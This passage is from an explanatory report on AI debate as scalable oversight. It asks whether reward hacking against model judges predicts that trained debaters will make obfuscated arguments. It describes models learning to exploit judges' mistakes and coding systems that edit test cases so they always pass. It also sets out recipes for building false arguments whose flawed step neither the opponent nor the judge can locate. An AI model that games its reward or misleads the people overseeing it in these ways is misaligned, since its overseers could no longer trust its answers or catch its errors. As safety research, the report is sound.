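# Does judge exploitation show that AI debaters will use obfuscated arguments?

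## What is AI debate, and why is reward hacking cited as evidence about it?

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two models argue about an answer, a judge reads the argument and picks a winner, and training then makes the winner's behaviour more likely. The judge can be a person or another model, and usually knows less than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways to supervise systems that are better at a task than their supervisors.

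In experiments with judges, models repeatedly learn to win by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Theorists also worry about the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a debater defends a falsehood with an argument so long and plausible that nobody can find the bad step. The exploitation seen in experiments can look like an early sign of this problem.

### How the training works

In the original version of debate, which is a zero-sum game, both models see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Neither model has to lie, since they choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

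The judge's verdict then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. Usually both debaters are copies of one model, so each trains against an opponent of equal strength, much as the programs that mastered Go did. Irving and colleagues point out that the finished model can state its answer without a debate, because the debate's purpose was to make the reward accurate during training.

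People cannot judge debates as fast as training produces them, so most experiments now use a language model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), for example, one copy of the model, the proposer, writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and another copy, the critic, argues that the solution is wrong. A smaller model reads both and votes eight times. If six votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge is frozen (not updated during training), so it does not improve as the debaters do.

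Debate is for tasks where a program can't check the answer. In the running example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small choices. It might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups, then write up the most surprising one as though it had planned to study it from the start. A person reading the finished paper could easily miss this, but a second model with the same skills and a reward for objecting has a better chance of catching it.

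### Why a weak judge might be enough

The original hope for AI debate was that a judge could settle a very large argument by looking at a very small part of it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The possible points and counterpoints form a huge tree, but the judge follows only one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each will have steered toward the point where the other is weakest, so how that path ends is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can count the score at the end without being able to evaluate the moves.

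Their clearest example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, so the rules make Alice also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. For a range of about a trillion, this takes some forty rounds, and the judge only has to do a little addition and test one number.

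The same reasoning has a general form. Write H(q, x, y) for the judge's verdict on question q after Alice says x and Bob replies y, with 1 for a win by Alice. Alice can win this short debate if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is some statement x that survives every possible reply y. Each further turn adds another quantifier, and the class of questions that the judge can settle grows accordingly. A judge who merely checks one model's answer can handle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With a debate whose length grows polynomially with the question, perfect play settles everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. What they take from it is that a weak judge need not be the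 bottleneck.

Whether debate works then depends on what they call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some kinds of question and fail for others. It holds in the prime-counting game because the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the error. A real model has limited computing power, and it may detect that Alice's total is wrong without being able to locate the error.

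### Reward hacking, and why judges invite it

Irving and colleagues also recognized the obvious objection that rewarding a model for convincing people sounds a lot like rewarding it for deceiving them. They replied in part that the problem is not unique to debate, because ordinary reinforcement learning already produces agents that exploit their reward functions. This is usually called reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way that does not serve, or even harms, the goal the reward stands for.

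Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a definition. They compare two reward functions. The true reward expresses what people want, and the proxy is what training actually uses. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π, meaning a way of behaving, can expect to collect. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

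J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it still omits the kitchen, but it never gives a higher score to the worse of two outcomes.

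Few proxies pass this test. If we allow every possible policy, including randomised ones, the only proxies that pass are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a proxy fails if a bad trade exists anywhere, whether or not training would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative. The difference between a flaw that exists and a flaw that training finds also matters for obfuscated arguments.

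When a judge supplies the reward, its verdict is a proxy for the true reward, which is whether the answer is correct. In experiments, researchers check correctness against an answer key (the ground truth) that they hide from the judge. Suppose the judge is right about 95 of every 100 ordinary answers. A wrong answer that it accepts still earns the same reward as a right one, and on a hard problem it can be far easier to produce. As the model tries thousands of answers, the kinds that the judge accepts become more common, so the wrong answers it rarely met at first can become most of what it sees. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, and a frozen judge cannot learn from its mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes the typical symptom, which is that the judge accepts more and more answers while accuracy stays flat or falls.

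Judge exploitation is reward hacking that works because the judge makes a mistake about material it can see. Some reward hacking doesn't depend on a judge's mistakes. For example, Li and colleagues mention coding systems that edit test cases so that they always pass, which doesn't involve persuading anyone.

Defenders of debate offer it as a remedy for reward hacking. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless designers add something to prevent it. They suggest adding an opponent who points out the errors. But the opponent is trained to win the same judge's vote and can exploit the same weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless designers restrict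 them, as the team did by capping the length of critiques.

### From reward hacking to obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion, and both debaters know it contains a flaw that neither can find with feasible effort. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described the problem in *Debate update* after running debates between people, many of them about physics. The honest debater knows and can say that the conclusion is false, but cannot identify the wrong step, so the dispute never narrows to anything the judge could check.

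This would be a worse problem for debate than a judge with a weakness for long answers. Designers can cap the length of an answer or train a better judge, whereas obfuscation defeats the narrowing-down that was the reason for having a debate in the first place. So it matters a good deal whether trained debaters will do it, and the record of reward hacking looks like relevant evidence. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

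1. Models that train against a fixed judge tend to learn to fool it.
2. Obfuscated arguments are a way to fool a judge, even when an opponent is there to object.
3. So models that train as debaters will tend to learn to make obfuscated arguments.

This numbered argument is reconstructed from different sources, some of which were written about other topics. The first premise draws on Brown-Cohen and Kenton's hypothesis and a good deal of experimental evidence.

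The second premise comes from Barnes and Christiano. They found that a dishonest debater could often create this kind of deadlock in ordinary language, and that this was hard to distinguish from honest play. They took this as a hint that fairly general dishonest strategies might exist. Barnes was more tentative in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. She guessed that a person could get good at producing such arguments with practice, but said that she and her colleagues had not robustly shown it.

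*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in print to the conclusion. It argues that when AI systems that do safety research are trained for human approval, the errors that remain will be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, errors that nobody can locate would be expected to survive training. Adding a critic might even strengthen this effect, because the critic removes bad arguments whose faults it can point to, while those whose faults it can't point to keep winning.

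This inference is fairly read as a claim about tendencies. Its supporters assume that reward hacking shows what reinforcement learning does with a judge's weaknesses, and that an argument with a flaw that can't be found exploits one more weakness. This doesn't require that every debater will obfuscate, that today's models already do, or that a model must intend to confuse anyone. If the assumptions are right, each new report of a hacked judge should make us somewhat more worried about obfuscation.

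The rest of this report examines whether 3 follows from 1 and 2. The first premise is well supported. The second is less secure, because it is unclear how often anyone can build an obfuscated argument. Even if some exist, debaters may not use them, because there may be easier ways to fool the judge. Training seems to favor those easier ways. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that the flaw a model exploits first is one that it already stumbles on fairly often and that the judge often lets through. A supporter can answer that debate is supposed to block the easier methods, which would make obfuscated arguments more attractive. That answer has some force, but it makes the conclusion depend on how hard it is for a model to find an obfuscated argument in the first place, and on whether "fooling the judge" means the same thing in both premises.

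## How does an obfuscated argument work?

An argument counts as obfuscated only if it meets several conditions at once, some of which concern the debaters more than the argument. Below, Alice defends a false answer and Bob, who is honest, tries to refute her.

### What has to hold

Nearly all the steps in Alice's argument must be correct, where a step is one claim or inference small enough for the judge to assess alone. Barnes and Christiano require that the argument be invalid because of only a small number of flawed steps. If a third of the steps were false, Bob could soon find a false one to show the judge by picking a few at random.

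The argument must also be too large to search. Whether it is depends on how many steps the debaters and the judge can check, so a fifty-step proof isn't too large if the judge has time to check every step.

Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, even though Bob can't say what is wrong with the argument for it. He reached the right answer without using Alice's steps, just as someone can know that a perpetual motion machine won't work without knowing which magnet its inventor has misunderstood. Barnes and Christiano expect the same of trained models, which may have learned concepts and instincts that answer a question quickly but are no help with an argument that takes a different approach.

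Neither Alice nor Bob can locate the flaw. If Alice knew which step was false, Bob would probably know too, because the two are usually copies of one model. So she has to build an argument without knowing where its weak point is. Bob can honestly say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

Finally, some honest arguments must look the same to the judge. Some true conclusions rest on long, complicated arguments in which every step has to hold. When an honest debater gives one of these, a dishonest opponent can reply that it contains a flaw they can't find. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says a flaw is unlikely, and another who says a flaw is likely but can't point to it. Barnes and Christiano add that the honest debater must be unable to persuade the judge that a flaw, if there were one, would have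 turned up by now. This may be because it wouldn't have, or because the debater knows that it would, but only from long experience that is hard to put into words.

### A number with two secret factors

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, using a test that reveals nothing about its factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors.

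Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors (presumably other than itself). Bob runs a primality test, which classifies the number as composite. To prove that the test is always right when it classifies a number as composite, he claims that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies this. Alice picks a number X and also makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. She chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, her two claims are equally likely to be wrong.

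Bob knows that at least one of them is wrong. He can't reliably tell which, because if he could, he could factor the number by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges. So he guesses, Alice divides the range he picked, and he has to guess again. In the blog post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Alice instead divides the whole range into many intervals at the start and claims that each one contains no factor. RSA-2048 has only two prime factors, so at most two of her claims are false, however many intervals she makes.

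Alice can also make the same complaint about Bob's proof. She says that it contains a mistake too, either in the lemma or in what he infers from it, and that she doesn't know which. Whichever argument the judge examines, he reaches a step that one debater calls correct and the other calls almost certainly correct. Bob's steps are always correct and Alice's are wrong only very rarely, so the judge would have to check a great many steps to notice a difference. If he could check that many, the debate would be unnecessary, because both sides could write out their whole proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

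Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would be a problem for debate, because the two arguments look very different. Bob can explain that a mistake in a proof about primality tests is much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. If nobody finds a mistake in his proof, it probably has none, but failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. Once the judge understands this, it can reject all arguments like Alice's. Barnes told Filan (2021) something similar, and added that the proof isn't very long.

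*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes another way to catch Alice. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims to know that an interval contains no factor when one of Bob's primes is in it, Bob can reveal that prime. This works because Bob can easily make a number whose factors he knows. The post gives other problems for which nobody can make such a test case. In the comments, its defenders also concede that the copy could answer "I don't know", and they have no rigorous way to count that answer against Alice.

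Whether an argument is obfuscated also depends on the debaters' ability, which in this example means how well they can factor large numbers. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two factors of a 270-digit number from the same family, which he found with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Alice's argument about RSA-896 would fail against an opponent who can factor it. RSA-2048 still seems out of reach. Germany's cybersecurity agency is reviewing a claim that someone has cracked it, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence for this.

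### One false step in a thousand

The factoring example relies on a special fact about large numbers. Barnes and Christiano's second construction needs only a supply of claims that the debaters can't settle. It uses statements of the form P ⇒ Q ("if P, then Q"), which are false only when P is true and Q is false.

Alice wants to defend a claim F, which is false. She picks some other claim A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and asserts two things:

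- A
- A ⇒ F

Her two assertions, A and A ⇒ F, together imply F. But F is false, so A ⇒ F is true only if A is false. Exactly one of the two assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

She then supports each assertion with two more. To defend A, she picks a claim B that is also a coin toss, and asserts B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, she picks a third coin toss, C, and asserts C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). Each pair really does imply the assertion it supports, so there is no gap in the logic for Bob to point at. The argument now has four steps at the bottom, and one of them is false:

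| Is A true? | The claim that decides the rest | The only false step |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| Yes | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| No | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| No | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

To check the table, first suppose that A is true. An "if … then" statement that ends in a truth is always true, so both steps that support A are true. A ⇒ F is false because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. If C is true, then C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is false for the same reason, and the longer step beside it is true because it starts from a falsehood. If C is false, the shorter step is true and the longer one is false. Now suppose that A is false. Then A ⇒ F and both of its supporting steps are true, and the same reasoning applies to B and the two steps that support A. If A, B and C are independent coin tosses, each row of the table has probability one quarter.

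Alice can repeat this as many times as she likes. To support any claim X, she picks a new coin toss P and asserts P ⇒ X and (P ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, both statements are true. If X is false, exactly one is false, which is P ⇒ X if P is true and (P ⇒ X) ⇒ X if P is false. When the original claim is false, each round of splitting therefore doubles the number of steps but leaves only one false step. After d rounds there are 2^d steps, and each has a 1 in 2^d chance of being the false one.

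Ten rounds give 1,024 steps. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 20/1,024, or about 2%, chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 512 for a 50% chance. Choosing the steps more cleverly doesn't help. Li and colleagues prove that, for an argument of this shape, even a checker that sees the whole argument and chooses each step based on earlier answers can change its chance of accepting the conclusion by at most m/2^d with m checks, provided that the judge's answers about individual steps are its only evidence.

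If Bob knows whether A, B, C and the rest are true, he can pick the false side at every split and reach the false step in ten choices, which is how he wins the prime-counting game of the previous section. So the obfuscated argument works only if Alice's coin tosses are unpredictable to Bob too, though he can know a few of them and still usually miss the false step. If he knows the answer at five of the ten splits and guesses at the other five, he reaches the false step one time in 32. Even if he has a 90% chance of picking the right side at each split, independently, he reaches it only about 35% of the time.

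The prime-counting game breaks down if the debaters are good at estimating but can't count every range exactly. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI in 2019, describes a counting game in which the debaters know the true total for a long range, can count exactly in short ranges, and must estimate in between. Alice claims a total that is slightly too high. She estimates the count for each half of the range, sees that the estimates add up to less than her total, and raises each by half the difference. Bob has the same estimates, so both halves look a little high to him, but neither looks clearly wrong. Alice has less to add to each range with each further split, and by the time the ranges are short enough to count, most of her figures are exactly right. If her total was too high by four and there are 1,024 short ranges, then with good estimates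 only about four of her final figures will be wrong.

### A recipe for ordinary language

People don't normally assert (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A when arguing about physics, and a judge would be suspicious of such a step, so Barnes and Christiano give a looser recipe. Alice starts with the answer she has to defend and looks for a related claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The claim should have enough substance that someone who wrongly accepted it could use it to support her answer, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say. She argues that the claim is true and that it implies her answer, then repeats the process for each of these two arguments.

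When a claim has a 50% chance of being true, Bob can only guess whether to attack the claim or the inference from it to Alice's answer. He would attack the claim if it had only a 5% chance of being true, and accept it and attack the inference if it had a 95% chance. After many rounds, Alice has either ended up defending something true or collected false claims that she may treat as established, and with enough of those she can support almost anything.

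The recipe is simple to state, but it's not obvious how often Alice can follow it. In each round, she needs a relevant and natural claim that neither debater can settle. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that this may often be hard, because the argument has to spread its chance of error over many steps. That is easy with prime factors, but the commenter thought that in other fields the debaters might be able to tell that the error can't be spread this way. It's also unclear whether training would lead a model to discover the recipe.

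### What happened in the physics debates

Most of the evidence that people can build such arguments comes from debates that Barnes and Christiano ran at OpenAI with several colleagues and paid contractors. The debaters, who knew much more physics than the judges, argued about short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level in a glass falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team recruited some of its judges on Mechanical Turk and Positly, two websites where people do small tasks for pay, and started screening judges after too many careless verdicts. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more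 than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

In the early debates, which had few rules, the dishonest debaters could use simpler tactics than obfuscated arguments. They ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. They also switched between meanings of a word. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, they could use "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and the air, whichever helped defend the point under attack. Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. Each round had to concern a single disputed claim, and a debater could question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who didn't know what had happened since. People can't be copied, so the team tried substitutes, such as letting the debaters go back and replay a round. These rules dealt with most of the evasion and ambiguity, but not with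 arguments whose flaw the honest debater couldn't find.

In an early case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far two pipes would squirt water. She was confident that without friction the water from both must travel equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which implies that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and its water would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

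The pipe example shows how someone can know a conclusion is false without being able to find the flaw. But the argument had only a handful of steps, so it doesn't illustrate one that is too large to search. Barnes was stuck because the physics was confusing, and a specialist in fluids might have found the error in minutes.

The later examples are closer to the full definition. Barnes and Christiano published dishonest arguments, drawn as branching trees of questions and answers, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They reported that they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. In the published examples, they saw no easy way to find the flaw without going through every point, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained it. They found the same tactic in debates without formal rules, but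 it was less clear that it helped there, because a dishonest debater already had many other ways to cause confusion.

This shows that capable people, trying hard, could write arguments that capable teammates found difficult to refute. It doesn't show how often such arguments win, or whether the flaws were really too hard to find. A commenter on the post pointed out that in the ball example the honest debater had doubted every part equally, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. The commenter asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaw. The reply was "Not systematically", with the hope that somebody would run such experiments. It also suggested that people may be naturally bad at this strategy and that models may be better at it.

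Barnes similarly told Filan that the team had written a number of these arguments and mostly judged them by eye. She thought she might find such an argument suspicious in mechanics, for instance because it avoided the simpler approach using energy, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. So the result depends quite a lot on who the debaters are. An expert can sense that an argument is suspicious when an outsider can't, but this only helps if the expert can convey it to the judge.

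### Why the judge can't simply refuse such arguments

A judge who rejects every argument that is too large to check will avoid being misled by obfuscated ones, but will also reject honest arguments, which can be just as large. Barnes and Christiano also wrote out parts of two honest arguments from their physics debates. Each already had twenty or thirty points, with much of the tree still to come, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a point to side with the honest debater. Suppose a finished argument has 60 steps, all of which must hold, and the judge is 99% sure of each. If the steps are independent, the judge should be only about 55% sure that they all hold, even if the argument is entirely correct.

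Spot checks hardly help. Suppose half of the large arguments a judge sees are honest and the other half each have one false step among 1,024. The judge checks 20 steps of one argument and finds nothing wrong. An honest argument always passes this test and a dishonest one passes 98% of the time, so passing raises the probability that the argument is honest from 50% to about 50.5%.

Barnes and Christiano found no other feature that would identify the dishonest arguments. Alice's argument may differ from the reasoning anyone would actually use to reach her answer, but an honest expert often has to give that sort of argument too, because the real reason for the expert's belief is an intuition or a shortcut that the judge has no grounds to trust. A commenter proposed that the honest debater could open a debate about whether the argument is suspicious in this way. The reply was that the grounds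 for suspicion are often a feeling, acquired over many physics problems, that an approach will get messy, and debate is bad at conveying that feeling.

When neither side can point to a flaw, the judge must still decide whether to accept the argument. If the judge accepts it, Alice wins with her falsehoods. If the judge rejects such arguments, anyone can defeat a true argument that is long enough by saying that there must be a mistake in it somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws, so the argument must either be short or be robust enough that it could fail only through many errors at once.

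Li and colleagues give a good example of a robust argument. Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers on some question support her claim, and everyone agrees to go with the majority. If the majority is actually against her, at most 49 papers support her, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of catching her. If she says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single misdescribed paper could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, he can win without checking any by showing that her argument is this fragile, even if she described all 50 correctly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, accept the same limitation, since their method can't tell true arguments of this kind from false ones either.

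Because of obfuscated arguments, Barnes and Christiano now think that debate between models with realistic computing power can settle only problems in the complexity class MA, instead of all of PSPACE. MA is roughly NP with a checker that may toss coins, so debate could settle not much more than a judge can by checking a single model's written proof.

In practice the loss may be smaller, because a judge who rejects an argument hasn't rejected its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an honest debater needs only one robust argument for each true answer, and that training would reward the debater for finding it. So the loss is limited to true answers that have no robust argument, or none that a debater can find. Nobody has measured how many there are. Li and colleagues consider the restriction to robust arguments natural, because they think we should distrust an argument that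 relies on a fuzzy human judgment at every step and fails if any of those judgments is wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe that only such arguments can justify many important decisions.

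## How does exploiting a judge's error differ from hiding a flaw?

When a false answer wins a debate, it has a flaw somewhere, and something kept that flaw from deciding the result. Two hypothetical questions help to identify what went wrong:

- If someone showed the judge the flawed step, would the judge rule on it correctly?
- Could an opponent as able as the winner find that step, for about as much effort as the winner put into the argument?

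If the judge would get the flawed step wrong even when shown it directly, the winner has exploited the judge. If the judge would get it right but the opponent can't find it, the argument may be obfuscated. The judge's error and the opponent's failure to find the step can each occur without the other, so there are four possible combinations. In the invented examples below, Alice claims that a charity took in more money than it spent last year. Both debaters know from the auditor's one-line summary that this is false.

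| Would the judge recognise the flaw? | Could the opponent find it? | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Alice adds up one page wrongly. Bob names the page, and the judge adds it up again. | Debate works |
| No | Yes | Alice counts a bank loan as income. Bob names the entry, but the judge thinks borrowed money is income. | Judge exploitation |
| Yes | No | One of 2,000 recorded donations never arrived. Neither debater knows which, and tracing each one takes a day. | Obfuscated argument |
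| No | No | One of 2,000 recorded donations was really a loan. Neither debater knows which, and the judge would count it as income anyway. | Both failures |

A judge that reads Alice's accounts without hearing from Bob may miss even the wrong addition. This is also judge exploitation, because the judge errs on material in front of it, but debate should prevent this kind of error. So when a model trained without an opponent fools its judge, we don't yet know whether an opponent would have helped.

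When both failures occur together, fixing only one will look useless. Teaching the judge about loans doesn't help if Bob still can't find the loan, and a judge who hasn't been taught will count it as income even if the designers help Bob find it.

### The full check and the shortcut

Irving makes a similar distinction in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). He treats debate as a shortcut through a much larger checking procedure, which would repeatedly split a question into smaller ones and have a person answer each of the smallest questions. The full procedure is too large for anyone to run, so the debaters choose one path through it. Irving then asks whether the full procedure would be safe, even with small disturbances, and whether training by debate leads to the same result.

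In the earlier argument, one of the 1,024 steps is false. A person who checked every step would find it, so debate fails only because it skips nearly all of them. But if the person believes the false step, checking all 1,024 also gives the wrong answer, and choosing a better path can't help.

Training can make a judge's rare errors common, and debaters have an extra way to cause this because they influence which questions the judge answers. Alice might learn to word her claims so that debates usually end on a question the judge gets wrong. Designers can read the transcripts to see which questions the trained debaters put to the judge. It's harder to find out whether the judge answered correctly, since debate is meant for subjects where nobody has an answer key.

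Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, make separate assumptions about the two problems. They outline the case a developer might make that an AI system doing research inside an AI company is safe. One assumption is that the rules of the debate prevent obfuscated arguments. Another is that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions people have to judge. To make those judgments more reliable, they exclude value judgments and restrict the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, partly because they expect people to have less systematic bias on such questions. This restriction doesn't address obfuscation, because even an unbiased judge would still face an argument with 1,024 steps and an opponent who can't say which step is false.

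Remedies for obfuscation can likewise leave the judge's errors uncorrected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier protocol in which the debaters write out the whole argument, so that Bob never has to guess which branch to follow. For a computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. Doing so gives up most of the efficiency that made debate attractive. A judge who misunderstands the code will also misunderstand the documentation.

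### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to stop obfuscation from paying, without asking for the whole argument. Bob no longer has to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each step is to be true, and Alice has to show where his numbers are wrong. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws "yes" or "no" at random with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
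2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely different combinations of them are.
4. The computer draws a set of true and false subclaims from Bob's probabilities, and works out whether they would make the current claim true. Alice earns a reward if Bob's old and new numbers disagree in the direction she predicted.
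5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. At the bottom, the judge rules on one small claim, and this ruling takes the place of the random draw.

From step 4 onwards, Alice's reward in each round is

a × (z − p),

times a weight that grows from round to round. Here p is Bob's probability for the current claim. The number a is 1 if Alice called p too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. The number z is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Whatever Alice gains in total, Bob loses.

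Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, nine true and one false, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Under the older rules, Bob would have to choose one to attack, and would choose wrongly nine times out of ten. Now he can say that Alice's claim is certainly false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives every subclaim a 90% probability of being true. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice earns nothing in step 4.

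She then picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten, the judge finds that the subclaim is true, and she earns 0.1. One time in ten, it is false, and she loses 0.9. On average, she earns 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. To profit, she would have to know more than Bob about which subclaims are true, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't.

### What the protocol requires

An honest Alice can do better, earning 0.1 every time if her claim and all ten subclaims are true and Bob gives the same numbers as before. But Bob then loses only 0.1 for denying a true claim outright, and with a hundred subclaims he would lose only 0.01. If the reward for a correct answer in step 1 were larger than this loss, Bob would gain by lying.

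The protocol therefore depends on how far small doubts about the subclaims can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10, because a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. A majority is more stable. In Li and colleagues' example, 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the majority would change only if about a quarter of the 66 didn't really support it, so ρ is about 4. Similarly, a programmer can check code with many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any single test matter little.

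The reward for a correct answer has to shrink by a factor of ρ with each extra round so that Bob gains nothing by lying. With d rounds, training therefore needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10. When an argument is less stable than the rules assume, an honest Alice may lose even though her answer is true, but Bob can still keep a dishonest Alice from gaining.

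These guarantees hold on average over many questions. The proof shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but not that training will find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the strategy with a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because each step requires the correct answers. They also tailor the strategy to one fixed version of Alice, so they recommend several training updates to Bob for every update to Alice.

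The bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice uses a few subclaims per round. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which came from that preprint's definition of stability.

### A biased judge still defeats it

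Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what would happen if people always rated positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which to pursue, so she can word them to suit the bias.

Suppose Alice argues that a faulty bridge is safe, and offers the subclaim that its welds passed inspection with excellent results. Bob knows they failed. If he gives the subclaim a 5% probability, the judge accepts it anyway and Alice, who said that 5% was too low, earns 0.95. If he anticipates the judge's decision and says 95%, his answer is inconsistent with the low probability he gave that the bridge is safe, and Alice earns her reward from the inconsistency. Steiner thought that Bob could not prevent Alice from being rewarded.

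Irving agreed that a systematic bias can break the full checking procedure before the debate protocol matters, and called this a big issue. He hoped that some protocols could withstand some kinds of systematic error. For example, Bob might have the right to overrule the judge on a small share of questions, so that Alice would need an argument that survives those changes. But the size of that share depends on which questions the designers count. If they count everyday questions, trained debaters may steer most debates toward strange questions that rarely come up in everyday life.

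Bob knew where the flaw was throughout, so obfuscation did not cause his trouble. If a model learned to win this way, that would be evidence that the judge is biased, but it would be little evidence of whether the model could construct an argument whose flaw Bob can't find.

### Does it solve the original problem?

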